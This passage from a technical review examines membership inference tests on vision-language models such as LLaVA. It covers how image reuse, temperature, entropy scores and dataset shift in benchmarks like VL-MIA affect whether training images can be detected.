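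In the remaining case, a group of near-duplicate images share one stock answer. For example, 20 frames from a security camera might all have the answer "The image shows a car park with several vehicles". If training on one frame also makes that answer more likely for the others, training once on each of the 20 frames could make it almost as likely as training 20 times on one frame would. The answer would be just as likely for a twenty-first frame that the model never trained on, so a peaked distribution would be hardly any evidence that a frame was in the training data.

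The runs that used a new picture in every epoch, always with the person's name as the answer, come closest to testing this. High accuracy on the held-out picture fits the prediction, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated the training pictures differently from the held-out one. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) cites earlier evidence that visual question answering systems can memorise information shared across many training samples. If a company's name is on hundreds of invoices, this kind of memorisation could expose the company without showing which invoices were in the training set.

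### How often LLaVA's images recur

LLaVA's instruction data often reuses images. The original set has 157,712 samples (*VIGC*, 2023), and its images come from COCO, whose training set has fewer images than that, so at least 39,000 samples must share an image with another sample. For LLaVA-1.5, *LLaVA-c* (2025) counts 364,100 samples with COCO images, more than half of the 624,610 samples that have an image (*OnceSelect*, 2026).

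| Instruction data | Samples with COCO images | COCO images | Average samples per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 157,712 | at most 118,287 | at least 1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO part | 364,100 | at most 118,287 | at least 3.1 |
| CAP2QA-COCO | 835,031 | 117,933 | 7.1 |

*Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* describes CAP2QA-COCO, in the last row, a set of questions and answers that ChatGPT models generated from COCO captions. The first two averages are minimums because they assume that the developers used every COCO training image. They also don't measure the spread, so some images could appear once and others ten times.

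LLaVA-1.5 repeats images almost as often as the original LLaVA but repeats wordings much less. Three epochs of the original data give each image at least four exposures on average, while one epoch of LLaVA-1.5 gives its COCO images at least three. An unduplicated triple gets three exposures in the original LLaVA and one in LLaVA-1.5.

Many of the repeats in LLaVA-1.5 also contain little text to memorise. According to *DICS* (2026), the mixture includes the original LLaVA data. If the COCO count includes all the original samples, they make up about 43 per cent of it, or roughly 1.3 of the 3.1 samples for an average image. Most of the rest probably come from the academic question sets, which have very short answers.

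Reuse also makes it harder to remove an image's influence by dropping samples at random. When Liu and colleagues dropped a random half of LLaVA-1.5's data, an image with three samples had a seven in eight chance of keeping at least one, so the model would still have trained on most such images. To measure counterfactual memorisation of an image, researchers have to remove every sample that uses it, but for one answer they can remove a single triple and keep the image.

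The same reuse can be harder to spot in newer mixtures because the repeated images appear under different dataset names. The researchers who ran the ten-epoch test found that LLaVA-OneVision's training data contain many of the same photographs under COCO, COCO Caption and RefCOCO. They suspect this is why COCO members were easier to recognise in that model than they had expected, but they didn't train a version without the duplicates to check.

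## How a preference for one wording is measured

People who suspect that a model was trained on their photographs can usually send it an image and a question, read the reply, and perhaps set the temperature. They can rarely see the token probabilities that researchers used in the ten-epoch experiment described earlier. Hu and colleagues designed four tests that use only the model's replies, and ran them on models they had trained themselves.

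### Models and data

The researchers trained four versions of LLaVA, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, and two versions of MiniGPT-4, using Vicuna. They kept the developers' default settings. For most of the LLaVA tests, they trained on a random 80 per cent of the 158,000 instruction samples and kept the other 20 per cent as non-members. One test needed a second model trained on separate data, so for that test they divided the samples into two training sets of about 63,000 and two non-member sets of about 16,000. MiniGPT-4's 3,500 samples were too few to divide, so they generated about 10,500 more by following its developers' procedure, mixed them with the originals and split the result at random into four parts.

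In this matched split, members and non-members are drawn at random from the same source, so they differ only in whether the model trained on them. The design is weaker for LLaVA because many triples share an image. If Hu and colleagues split the data by triple, as their description suggests, the model had also trained on some of the non-member images, paired with other questions. That would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

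### From single items to sets

The simplest measurement compares the model's reply with the reference answer. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of the two vectors is the score. This measurement gave an AUC of 0.567 for single items (the paper's histogram is labelled 0.571). With 1,000 items in each group, chance moves an AUC by about 0.013, so the difference from 0.5 is real but small.

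Hu and colleagues therefore scored sets of items. Averaging over g items leaves the gap between members and non-members as it was but shrinks the noise by a factor of √g. If the scores are independent and normally distributed,

AUC for g items = Φ(√g × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one item))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.567, this gives 0.65 for 5 items, 0.78 for 20 and 0.95 for 100. As with several questions about one invoice, averaging raises the AUC without any stronger memory of an item. A high AUC for sets is therefore good evidence that training shifted the model's replies on average, and it can help the owner of a whole dataset. It can't tell the owner of one photograph much about that photograph.

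With 100 items per set, the AUC stayed above 0.8 even when up to a fifth of the items in a set had the opposite membership status from the rest.

### The four tests

The auditor trains a similar model, called a shadow model, on similar data, so that the auditor knows which items were in its training set (the members). For each set of items, the auditor queries the shadow model at 16 temperatures and records the mean and variance of the similarity scores at each temperature. A small neural network learns to distinguish member sets from non-member sets using these 32 numbers, and the auditor then applies it to the model under investigation. On LLaVA with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, accuracy was above 0.8 with 5 items per set and about 0.9 with 10.

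This is the most demanding test, because the auditor needs suitable data and enough computing power to train a comparison model. When the comparison model for MiniGPT-4 had only a quarter as much training data as the target, the share of 40-item member sets that the test identified fell from 82 to 63 per cent. Hu and colleagues think the comparison model overfitted its smaller dataset, so the classifier was calibrated to stronger signs of membership than the target model showed.

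**A reference set.** Here the auditor has some items that are known to be non-members, such as images published after the model's release. The auditor queries the model once per item, at temperature 0.1, and compares the mean similarity score of the target set with that of the reference set:

p = 1 − Φ((s̄ₜ − s̄ᵣ) / √(σₜ²/gₜ + σᵣ²/gᵣ))

In this formula, s̄ is a mean score, σ a standard deviation and g a number of items, with t for the target set and r for the reference set. A small p suggests that the target set consists of members. If the means are 0.86 and 0.84 and both standard deviations are 0.05, p is about 0.10 with 20 items in each set and about 0.002 with 100.

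Noise in either the target set or the reference set limits the result. With 70 target items, the AUC was 0.78 with 10 reference items and 0.95 with 80. Hu and colleagues got similar AUCs when they used known members as the reference set and reversed the decision. In practice, images published after the model's release could differ from the training images in ways other than membership, which could also make p small.

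An auditor without a reference set can query the model at a low and a high temperature, usually 0.1 and 1.6, and measure how much closer the low-temperature replies are to the reference answers than the high-temperature ones. The auditor treats a larger drop in similarity as a sign that the tested set was in the training data. For sets of 100 reasoning questions, the AUC was 0.94.

**Repeated descriptions.** The last test needs only images. The model describes each image ten times at temperature 0.5, and the auditor averages the similarity of all 45 pairs of descriptions. If the model strongly prefers one wording, the descriptions should resemble one another. The AUC was 0.60 for sets of 20 images, 0.72 for 100 and 0.85 for 300.

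The choice of temperature matters a lot. For sets of 300, the AUC was only 0.73 at temperature 0.1, where descriptions of non-members hardly vary either, and 0.72 at temperature 1, where descriptions of members vary too. Asking for more than ten descriptions helped very little.

Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (2026) that the test also does poorly on small samples. They instead use CLIP to measure how well a single description matches its image, and report an AUC of 0.821 for individual images in a pilot experiment. But their members and non-members come from different years of Flickr, so the score may reflect differences between the photographs. Hu and colleagues tried a related measure of image-text agreement on their matched split and found it completely ineffective.

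### Wording and meaning

For most tests, Hu and colleagues also measured similarity with Rouge-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. The table gives AUCs for the reference-set test on LLaVA with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

| Type of question | Meaning, 20 items | Word overlap, 20 items | Meaning, 100 items | Word overlap, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
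| Conversation | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Detailed description | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Word overlap separated members from non-members better for every type of question, and also in the comparison-model test. Hu and colleagues argue that a good model understands new images about as well as training images, so the meaning of its replies differs little between them. Training instead changes which synonyms the model chooses, and word overlap is more sensitive to that choice.

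This is good evidence for a response preference, but it doesn't separate wording from content. A question about the difficulties facing the people in the car park has several reasonable answers. A model might have learned from the reference answer to mention the shortage of space, which would raise the word overlap even if the model had no preference for the answer's wording. The sentence-pair experiment by Wei and colleagues avoids this problem for text, because both sentences in a pair have the same meaning. A similar test for images would compare the probability of each reference answer with the probability of a faithful rewording, for both members and non-members.

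The weak result for detailed descriptions is more surprising, because a long description seems to offer many choices of wording and so might be expected to show the clearest sign of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that the picture largely determines what a description must contain, so the model gets close to the reference answer whether or not it trained on it. House style probably contributes, because descriptions of members and non-members share it.

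Descriptions like the one of the car park are therefore among the harder items to detect from replies. An auditor with 20 of them would get an AUC of about 0.7.

Word overlap works better than embeddings except in the two-temperature test. With 100 reasoning questions, that test had an AUC of 0.94 using embeddings and 0.69 using word overlap. Replies deteriorate badly at temperature 1.6, and Hu and colleagues think embeddings capture the resulting changes in meaning better. They don't explain why using 100 reasoning questions instead of 20 raised the word-overlap AUC by less than two percentage points, although larger sets helped a lot in the other tests.

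### Longer answers

Answer length may be another reason descriptions are hard to detect. Hu and colleagues grouped replies by length and tested sets of 20 with embeddings. For replies of 300 to 400 characters, the AUC was 0.89 with a reference set and 0.82 with two temperatures. For replies of 1,100 to 1,200 characters, the corresponding AUCs were 0.78 and 0.74.

Their explanation is that each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. If the reply to a training question starts with "The image shows" when the reference answer has "The image is", the model is continuing a sentence it didn't train on, and later differences accumulate. In the longer version of their paper, Hu and colleagues suggest scoring only the opening of each reply, which seems sensible, but they don't test it there.

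The drop with length may apply only to text the model writes freely. An auditor with access to token probabilities can supply the reference answer, so that every token follows the correct earlier tokens and early differences cannot accumulate.

### Training the language model or freezing it

With 80 items per set, the comparison-model test classified 99.1 and 99.7 per cent of sets correctly for the two larger LLaVA models, and 93.2 and 96.7 per cent for the two smaller ones. For the two MiniGPT-4 models, whose language model stays frozen, accuracy was 90 per cent with the smaller language model and 83 per cent with the larger one. This is at least consistent with the idea that frozen parameters can't store training items.

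The classifier had little MiniGPT-4 data to learn from, which probably explains part of the gap between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. With only eight input numbers and 40 items per set, it reached 88.5 per cent on the larger MiniGPT-4 model.

The reference-set test gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't need a classifier. With 80 items at temperature 0.1, the average p-value was about 0.000007 for LLaVA and 0.07 for MiniGPT-4, both with the larger Vicuna. Other differences between the two training recipes could still explain some of this large gap.

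The MiniGPT-4 results for large sets warrant more caution than the paper suggests. If the four parts of the MiniGPT-4 data were equal in size, each had about 3,500 items, so 1,000 sets of 200 would use each item about 57 times on average. Any chance difference between the member and non-member pools then recurs across the sets, and averaging makes it look like a strong signal.

The two-temperature results suggest that this happened. Comparing temperatures 0.05 and 0.1 gave MiniGPT-4 an AUC of 0.20, as if non-members were far more sensitive than members to a tiny change. Other pairs gave AUCs as high as 0.98. LLaVA, with its much larger pools, had an AUC of 0.50 for temperatures 0.05 and 0.1, and its AUC rose fairly smoothly as the temperatures moved apart, so the evidence from LLaVA is much more reliable.

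### Does temperature reveal membership?

To explain the two-temperature test, Hu and colleagues argue that training gives the reference token a much higher score than other tokens, so its probability is very high at low temperature and falls steeply as the temperature rises. For non-members, several tokens have similar scores, so the reference token's probability falls less.

A small calculation shows that this doesn't hold in general. Suppose the top token has a score lead g over each of n equally placed rivals. At temperature T, its probability is

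p = 1 / (1 + n e^(−g/T))

With three rivals, a strong lead and a weak lead give these probabilities:

| Lead | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 4 | 1.00 | 0.948 | 0.711 |
| g = 1 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.355 |

From temperature 1 to 2, the token with the strong lead loses 0.24 and the one with the weak lead loses 0.12, as the argument predicts. From 0.1 to 1, the order reverses: the strong lead costs only 0.05 and the weak one 0.52. The rate of change explains why:

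dp/dT = −p(1 − p) g / T²

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 1, so temperature barely affects the probability of a token with a big lead until the temperature is high enough to narrow that lead.

The leading token's probability also depends on the number of rival tokens. With a lead of 8 over each of three rivals, its probability is 0.999 at temperature 1 and 0.948 at temperature 2. With the same lead over 1,000 rivals, the probabilities are 0.749 and 0.052. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but most are far behind the leader, so the effect depends on how many are close enough to reduce its probability noticeably.

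The test still works on LLaVA between temperatures 0.1 and 1, with an AUC of 0.95 for sets of 200, probably because training changes which token ranks first. Suppose four wordings are close, and training has given "is" a logit 1 higher than each of the others. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowers the probability of "is" from 1.00 to 0.475. If the model had not trained on the item, "shows" might have had that lead instead, and the same temperature change would raise the probability of "is" from almost 0 to 0.175. A slight preference among close wordings is therefore enough to make members more sensitive to temperature. Hu and colleagues didn't measure token probabilities, so this explanation is an inference from the formula.

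At very high temperatures, members may fall further for a simpler reason, which is that they started closer to the reference answer. If every reply turns into nonsense, members and non-members end up about equally far from it. But word overlap should then do well in the two-temperature test, since it separates members from non-members best at low temperature, and it does not do well.

The paper supports its argument with a chart of token probabilities. As the temperature rises from 0.1 to 1, the reference token's probability falls from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member and from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member. These figures are almost certainly illustrative. The chart has just nine tokens, with scores between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't say that the scores come from a model. If the reference token scored 0.5 higher than eight equally scored rivals, its probability would be 0.95 at temperature 0.1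 and 0.17 at temperature 1, very close to the member's figures. The chart therefore shows that a suitable choice of scores can produce the effect, but not how often LLaVA's scores look like that.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, applied the two-temperature idea to individual videos. They queried a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-Video, and added measures of each video's motion and length, because a fast or long video is harder to describe consistently. The AUC was 0.68. They suggest that training may give the model a "sharper conditional preference" around a video and its text. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Their members and non-members also come from different datasets, and matching the two groups by video length removes only one of the possible differences.

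### Entropy when there is no reference answer

With access to token probabilities, an auditor can measure directly how peaked the distributions are. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, do this with Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes the ordinary entropy introduced earlier. For a distribution p and a setting α,

H_α(p) = (1 / (1 − α)) × log Σ pⱼ^α

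The formula divides by zero at α = 1, but its limit there is ordinary entropy. As α grows, the most likely token counts for more, and at α = ∞ the measure is the negative log of the highest probability. For the opening words "The", "A" and "It" with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy in nats is 0.67 at α = ½, 0.39 at α = 1, 0.20 at α = 2 and 0.11 at α = ∞. If each word has a probability of one third, the entropy is 1.10 for every α.

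Li and colleagues propose a score called MaxRényi-K%, which averages the Rényi entropies of the most uncertain positions in a text, the K per cent where that entropy is highest. A lower score suggests membership in the training data. At K = 100 the score is the average over all positions, and K = 0 stands for the single highest entropy. Li and colleagues tried K at 0, 10 and 100, and α at ½, 1, 2 and ∞.

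Suppose a ten-token description has eight nearly forced tokens with an entropy of 0.02 each, one mild choice at 0.20 and one open choice at 1.10. MaxRényi-10% is 1.10, the entropy of the open choice alone, while the average over all ten positions is 0.15. If training lowers the open choice's entropy to 0.20, MaxRényi-10% drops by 0.90 and the average by only 0.09. Using only the most uncertain positions makes sense if training mainly affects choices between wordings, but the score then depends on very few tokens and can be noisy.

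To test an image, the auditor asks the model to describe it, then feeds the image, the request and the description back in and reads the model's next-token distribution at each position. The auditor doesn't need the reference answer, but the score therefore measures only how strongly the model favours particular tokens, not whether they match that answer. Entropy can be low at a position because the model memorised the token or because the image makes it obvious.

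Li and colleagues therefore also define a version for known answers, ModRényi, which depends on the probability of the actual next token y. In the limit α = 1 it is

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ pⱼ log(1 − pⱼ), summing over every token except y

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three possible tokens, ModRényi is 0.016 when the reference token has probability 0.9 and 4.92 when it has probability 0.05. Ordinary entropy is 0.39 in both cases, so only ModRényi distinguishes a preference for the reference wording from an equally strong preference for another wording.

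On one set of images in the VL-MIA benchmark, the average Rényi entropy of LLaVA's generated description at α = ½ gave an AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.667 for ordinary loss. When the non-members were AI-generated pictures based on captions of the members, the AUCs were 0.575 and 0.564 respectively. Because the benchmark's members and non-members have different sources, these results are weak evidence of how much of the signal comes from memorisation. Tests of the same score on a matched split are more useful.

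### Memorised or merely easy

*Tracing Training Footprints* (Zheng, Zhang and Wan, 2025) provides such a split and a test for whether a likely token is memorised or just easy to predict. One of its examples is a reference answer about two wheelbarrows used as planters. "Wheelbarrows" is a rare word, so a text-only method treats it as hard to predict, even though it is easy to predict from an image that clearly shows the wheelbarrows.

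Their method, PC-MMIA, adds mild random noise to the image and then subtracts the same noise from the original, which gives two slightly altered copies. For each token of the reference answer, it calculates

δᵢ = log pᵢ(original) − ½ [log pᵢ(noise added) + log pᵢ(noise subtracted)]

A large δ means that the token becomes much less likely when the image changes slightly. Zheng and colleagues expect this of memorised tokens, and expect predictions that rest on general skill to be more stable. The method turns the δ values into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the log probabilities:

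wᵢ = exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(δⱼ)

score = Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(original)

Suppose an answer has two tokens with log probabilities of −0.1 and −0.7, which average −0.40. If noise affects only the likelier token, so that δ is 1 for that token and 0 for the other, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the score rises to −0.26. If noise affects only the less likely token, the score falls to −0.54. A token's high probability therefore raises the membership score most when it depends on the exact image.

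Zheng and colleagues took 4,500 to 5,000 items from each of three datasets, split each sample at random, and mixed the members into the normal instruction data of LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, a 17-billion-parameter model. NoCaps and Flickr30K contain short captions, while PixMo's answers vary widely in length. The table gives AUCs for single items with LLaVA-1.5, and for PC-MMIA with both models.

| Score | NoCaps | Flickr30K | PixMo |
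|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the reference answer | 0.671 | 0.651 | 0.692 |
| MaxRényi-10% | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.723 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| PC-MMIA | 0.735 | 0.703 | 0.754 |
| PC-MMIA on CogVLM | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.781 |

Min-K%++ averages the scores of the least likely tokens after adjusting for the whole distribution at each position. PC-MMIA clearly performed best on PixMo. On Flickr30K, the difference between PC-MMIA and Min-K%++ was within chance variation, which was nearly 0.01.

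In further experiments, scoring items by their average δ, without the probabilities, gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5, so sensitivity to noise alone carries some information about membership. Adding noise in only one direction worked nearly as well as adding it in both. Without normalised weights, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.68, about the same as for plain loss.

A sensitive token isn't necessarily memorised. A model reading a small, blurred sign may stop recognising the word when the image gets noisier, even if it never trained on the photograph. Conversely, a model might still produce a memorised stock phrase despite the noise, because the question alone is enough to prompt it. Measuring δ for the same tokens in a model trained without the item would distinguish these cases, but Zheng and colleagues didn't do that.

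They also found that the AUC rose slightly with answer length, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it fell. PC-MMIA scores a supplied answer, and this difference in method could explain the conflicting results. But the rise was at most about 0.03, with 100 samples in each length group, so it could be due to chance.

The most striking result may be the AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 from plain loss. Zheng and colleagues say they kept the original training settings, which for LLaVA-1.5 would mean a single epoch, so each member had one exposure among more than 665,000 samples. The AUC is well above the 0.54 or so that Wei and colleagues measured for text after one exposure in pretraining. This suggests that one exposure during instruction tuning can leave a measurable trace when the auditor has both the exact reference answer and its token probabilities.

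Even so, the trace is too weak to identify many individual items. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, PC-MMIA found 14.7 per cent of the NoCaps members on LLaVA-1.5. If 100 of 100,000 images were members, it would flag about 15 members and 1,000 non-members.

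## Whether the signal is memory or a difference between datasets

Researchers who study a finished model often can't arrange a matched split, because its developers trained on all the data they had. The researchers then have to take non-members from another source, and a membership test may detect the difference between the two sources instead of memory.

### How VL-MIA's images differ

VL-MIA, a standard benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024, has this problem. Its Flickr set contains 300 members from COCO, whose photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr before 2014, and 300 non-members uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards. The late date guarantees that LLaVA-1.5 never trained on the non-members, but cameras, habits and subjects changed in the decade between the two groups.

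The members of the DALL-E set are web images that LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and a third model were all trained on in their first stage of training. VL-MIA pairs each one with a non-member that DALL-E 2, an image generator, produced from the member's caption. Both images in a pair have the same subject, but the non-member is AI-generated.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested how well a blind classifier, which has access to the images but not the model, could separate the groups. They trained a small image-recognition network on half of each set and tested it on the other half. Its AUC on the Flickr set was 0.991. None of the membership scores they computed from LLaVA-1.5's output exceeded 0.67 on the same set.

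Other blind classifiers give some idea of what the difference is. In the table of AUCs below, the first three rows come from Zhu and colleagues, the fourth from Miyamoto and colleagues, and the last from *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026).

| What the blind classifier uses | Flickr set | DALL-E set |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image, through a small network | 0.991 | 0.874 |
| Counts of the objects in the picture | 0.820 | 0.532 |
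| Ten numbers describing coarse and fine detail | not given | 0.996 |
| Features from DINOv2, a general image model | 0.949 | 0.729 |
| Simple statistics of colour, texture and detail | 0.991 | 0.999 |

COCO has more natural scenes and wildlife, such as giraffes, and the newer photographs have more manufactured objects, such as ships. Counting objects can therefore separate the two groups in the Flickr set. It fails on the DALL-E set, where each pair shares a subject, but fine texture identifies the generated pictures almost every time. Adding images doesn't remove the difference, since Emelyanov and colleagues got AUCs of 0.986 and 0.993 on two larger versions of the Flickr set.

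VL-MIA also has a text set, which is a limited test of response preference. Its members are answers from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and its non-members are answers of the same length that GPT-4 wrote to the same questions about the same images. The two groups differ in style, and a blind classifier that uses only the text reached 0.849 on the shorter answers and 0.955 on the longer ones, not far below the best published membership results of 0.962 and 0.993. The test also replaces the photograph with a black image and omits the question, so it can't measure a preference that depends on either.

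### Comparing groups with the same status

A blind classifier shows that a shortcut exists, but not that membership tests rely on it. The classifier learns from labelled examples of both groups, whereas most membership scores are fixed formulas applied to the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore rearranged VL-MIA's images into comparisons where a test that truly measures membership should find no difference.

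One comparison used two groups of members, the COCO photographs and the web images from the DALL-E set. The other used two groups of non-members, the recent Flickr photographs and the generated pictures. Zhu and colleagues applied MaxRényi-K%, the entropy score that VL-MIA's developers proposed, to LLaVA-1.5's predictions over the request. Its AUC was 0.848 on the two groups of members and 0.799 on the two groups of non-members, but only 0.666 on the real Flickr set.

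Some of the 0.848 in the comparison of members could come from a difference in exposure. LLaVA-1.5 trains on each COCO image in several instruction samples, but it may have used the web images only once, in the first stage, when only the projector was trainable. The comparison of non-members doesn't have this problem, because the model trained on neither group.

The next table gives AUCs for LLaVA-OneVision, scored on its own descriptions. Perplexity measures average loss per token, and the fourth row is the repeated-description test by Hu and colleagues. The last column gives results from the matched COCO test described below.

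| Score | Flickr set | Two groups of non-members | Matched COCO split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.145 | 0.677 | 0.515 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.801 | 0.446 | 0.529 |
| MaxRényi-K% | 0.955 | 0.799 | 0.568 |
| Similarity of repeated descriptions | 0.216 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| Blind classifier | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.490 |

The 0.145 is as informative as the 0.955, because it means that perplexity separated the groups well but in the wrong direction. The model was more confident about photographs it had never trained on. Memory should make a model more confident about members, so something else about the images must have outweighed that effect.

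These comparisons don't show how much of any particular Flickr result comes from the shift, because they pair different sources, and COCO could differ from recent Flickr photographs in one way and from web images in another. But the comparisons do show that a high AUC on VL-MIA can't be taken as evidence of memory without a further check.

### What remains on matched splits

To find fairer datasets, Zhu and colleagues devised a measure called WiRED. It compares the distance between two groups of images with the ordinary variation inside one of them:

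WiRED = distance(group 1, group 2) / distance(one part of group 1, another part of group 1)

They calculate it once for the content of the images and once for fine detail, and keep the larger value. A value near 1 means the groups are about as similar as two samples from the same source. The Flickr set scores 2.10 and the DALL-E set 3.00. Since the calculation takes about ten seconds for 600 images and needs no training, an auditor could also use it to check whether a reference set resembles the images under investigation.

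Four families of open models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Cambrian-1 and Molmo) trained on COCO's training portion but not its test portion. Zhu and colleagues took 300 images from each portion. WiRED was 0.97 and the blind classifier's AUC was 0.490, so the images alone provided almost no information about which portion they came from. The highest AUC for any score on any model was 0.568.

With 300 images in each group, chance moves an AUC by about 0.024, so most of these results are individually compatible with guessing. They are less clearly null as a group, because 23 of the 24 AUCs that use token probabilities from the model's own description are above 0.5, and the average of all 24 is 0.535. This could be a faint trace of training, or the 300 members could happen to be slightly easier to describe. Because all four models described the same 600 images, that difference would give every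 model the same small advantage.

Results on charts, documents and diagrams from the instruction data of LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo were no better. AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 across six datasets, and on three of them the blind classifier also reached 0.57 or 0.58.

### Looking inside the model

A weak result might only mean that the model's output doesn't reveal what its parameters store. Zhu and colleagues therefore recorded the vectors that the vision encoder and the language model compute while describing an image, and trained probes, which are classifiers, to separate members from non-members using those vectors. The best average AUC on COCO was 0.65, for LLaVA-OneVision's language model. Most of the others were between 0.50 and 0.60. Using other layers, longer descriptions or versions of LLaVA-OneVision with up to 72 billion parameters made little difference.

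The probes did better on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, with AUCs of about 0.73. But a probe, like a blind classifier, learns from labelled examples and can use any difference between the images. InfoVQA was one of the sets where the blind classifier beat chance, so the probes' higher AUCs may reflect such a difference rather than memory. The COCO probes could easily have missed a weak signal, because each had at most 600 images to learn from and thousands of numbers per image.

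Zhu and colleagues also tried to estimate the best result that any classifier could achieve from these vectors. The Bayes error rate is the error that remains even with perfect knowledge of how members and non-members are distributed:

lowest error = average of (1 − probability of the likelier status, given the vectors)

If seven in ten images that produce a certain internal state in the model are members of the training set, the best guess for all of them is "member", which is wrong three times in ten. Most of Zhu and colleagues' estimates of the lowest possible error were between 20 and 30 per cent, which would limit accuracy to 70 to 80 per cent.

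Their control experiment makes this figure hard to use. They applied the same method to vectors from an image-recognition network that had trained on neither group, so the true lowest error should be close to 50 per cent, but the estimate was 22.3 per cent. Six of the eight COCO estimates for the vision-language models were higher than that, so by this method, members and non-members were harder to separate in most of the models that had trained on the members than in a network that hadn't. Zhu and colleagues call the estimate highly optimistic, and on 600 images it seems unable to distinguish a weak signal from none. It also doesn't apply to tests that use a known answer or pool many images.

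### OpenLVLM-MIA

Miyamoto and colleagues built an open LLaVA-style model whose training images are all public, which allows a larger test. Their benchmark, OpenLVLM-MIA, has 6,000 images, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages (the vision encoder, the projector and instruction tuning).

The ten methods they tested are three kinds of score at different settings: perplexity, Min-K%, which scores the least likely tokens, and MaxRényi-K%. AUCs ranged from 0.407 to 0.527 across all stages. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-members, the best method found 7.8 per cent of members.

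The lowest results aren't chance, although Miyamoto and colleagues describe all the results as chance-level. With 1,000 images per group, an AUC of 0.407 is about seven standard errors below 0.5. That result is from the projector stage, where the non-members come from a different web collection, COYO-700M. A blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.583 at this stage. A leftover difference between the two collections would explain both numbers. The encoder stage has the same weakness to a smaller degree, with a blind AUC of 0.554.

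The instruction-tuning stage has the cleanest comparison and matters most here. Its non-members come from a held-out portion of the same data, and the blind classifier's score of 0.515 isn't significantly different from guessing. The membership AUCs were between 0.484 and 0.527. The highest is about two standard errors above 0.5, which is unremarkable among several dozen results.

Miyamoto and colleagues excluded training images from the non-members by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but resizing or recompressing an image changes its fingerprint completely. Some non-members, especially those from the web, may therefore be other versions of training images, which could hide a little memorisation.

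### The size of the training set

A controlled experiment on CLIP can help explain why a signal might disappear, although CLIP doesn't write answers. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) trained three CLIP models on 4, 40 and 400 million image-caption pairs, each for 32 epochs with the same settings. Members and non-members came from the same shuffled collection. The membership score was the similarity between an image and its caption.

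| Training pairs | Exposures per pair | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 32 | 0.941 |
| 40 million | 32 | 0.625 |
| 400 million | 32 | 0.511 |

So 32 exposures can leave a strong trace or almost none, depending on how much else the model learns. Gomez derives an upper limit on the average similarity gap between members and non-members. The limit is proportional to T/N, where T is the number of epochs and N is the number of pairs. The proof assumes a single update per epoch, which is far from real training, but the measured gaps did shrink almost exactly in proportion to 1/N. The AUCs follow this proportion less closely. Converted to standard deviations, the separation they measure fell by a factor of about 5 over the first tenfold increase in data and about 11 over the second.

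In another example of the dataset problem from the same paper, the members came from one web collection and the non-members from three others, and a classifier that read only the captions had an AUC of 0.984. Published attacks had seemed to perform well in that kind of comparison, but their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.51 on the matched split.

At the other extreme, Emelyanov and colleagues tuned open vision-language models with LoRA on small Russian-language benchmarks and trained a detector called FiMMIA. The detector compares a model's loss on the original text with its loss on 24 altered versions, with words masked, deleted, repeated or swapped. For images, its average AUC was 0.887, rising to at least 0.96 when the detector had been developed on the same model.

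The detector is trained by comparing the losses of a tuned and an untuned model on the same items, so it can't rely on differences between the images. But tuning also teaches a model the language and answer format of the benchmarks, so the detector might flag a model that was trained on similar questions but never on the particular item. The paper doesn't give the number of tuning epochs, which makes the result hard to compare with others.

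### Alignment between image and description

Researchers still report strong results on VL-MIA with newer methods. In May 2026, Li and colleagues (a different team from VL-MIA's) proposed an alignment method that uses CLIP to compare a description with its image. It had an AUC of 0.821 for LLaVA-1.5 on the Flickr set. They attribute this to memory, which they say leads the model to describe members precisely and make more errors on non-members. In their example, the model mistakes a toy tractor on a backyard path for a real one on a snowy road.

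The figure shows that LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO photographs match the pictures better than its descriptions of photographs from 2024 do. Memory could cause that, but the COCO photographs could also be easier to describe, or easier for CLIP to match with text. The main experiments don't include a matched split or a model known not to have trained on either group. A simple check would be to have people write captions for both groups and score those captions with CLIP. If the gap remained, memory in LLaVA couldn't explain that difference.

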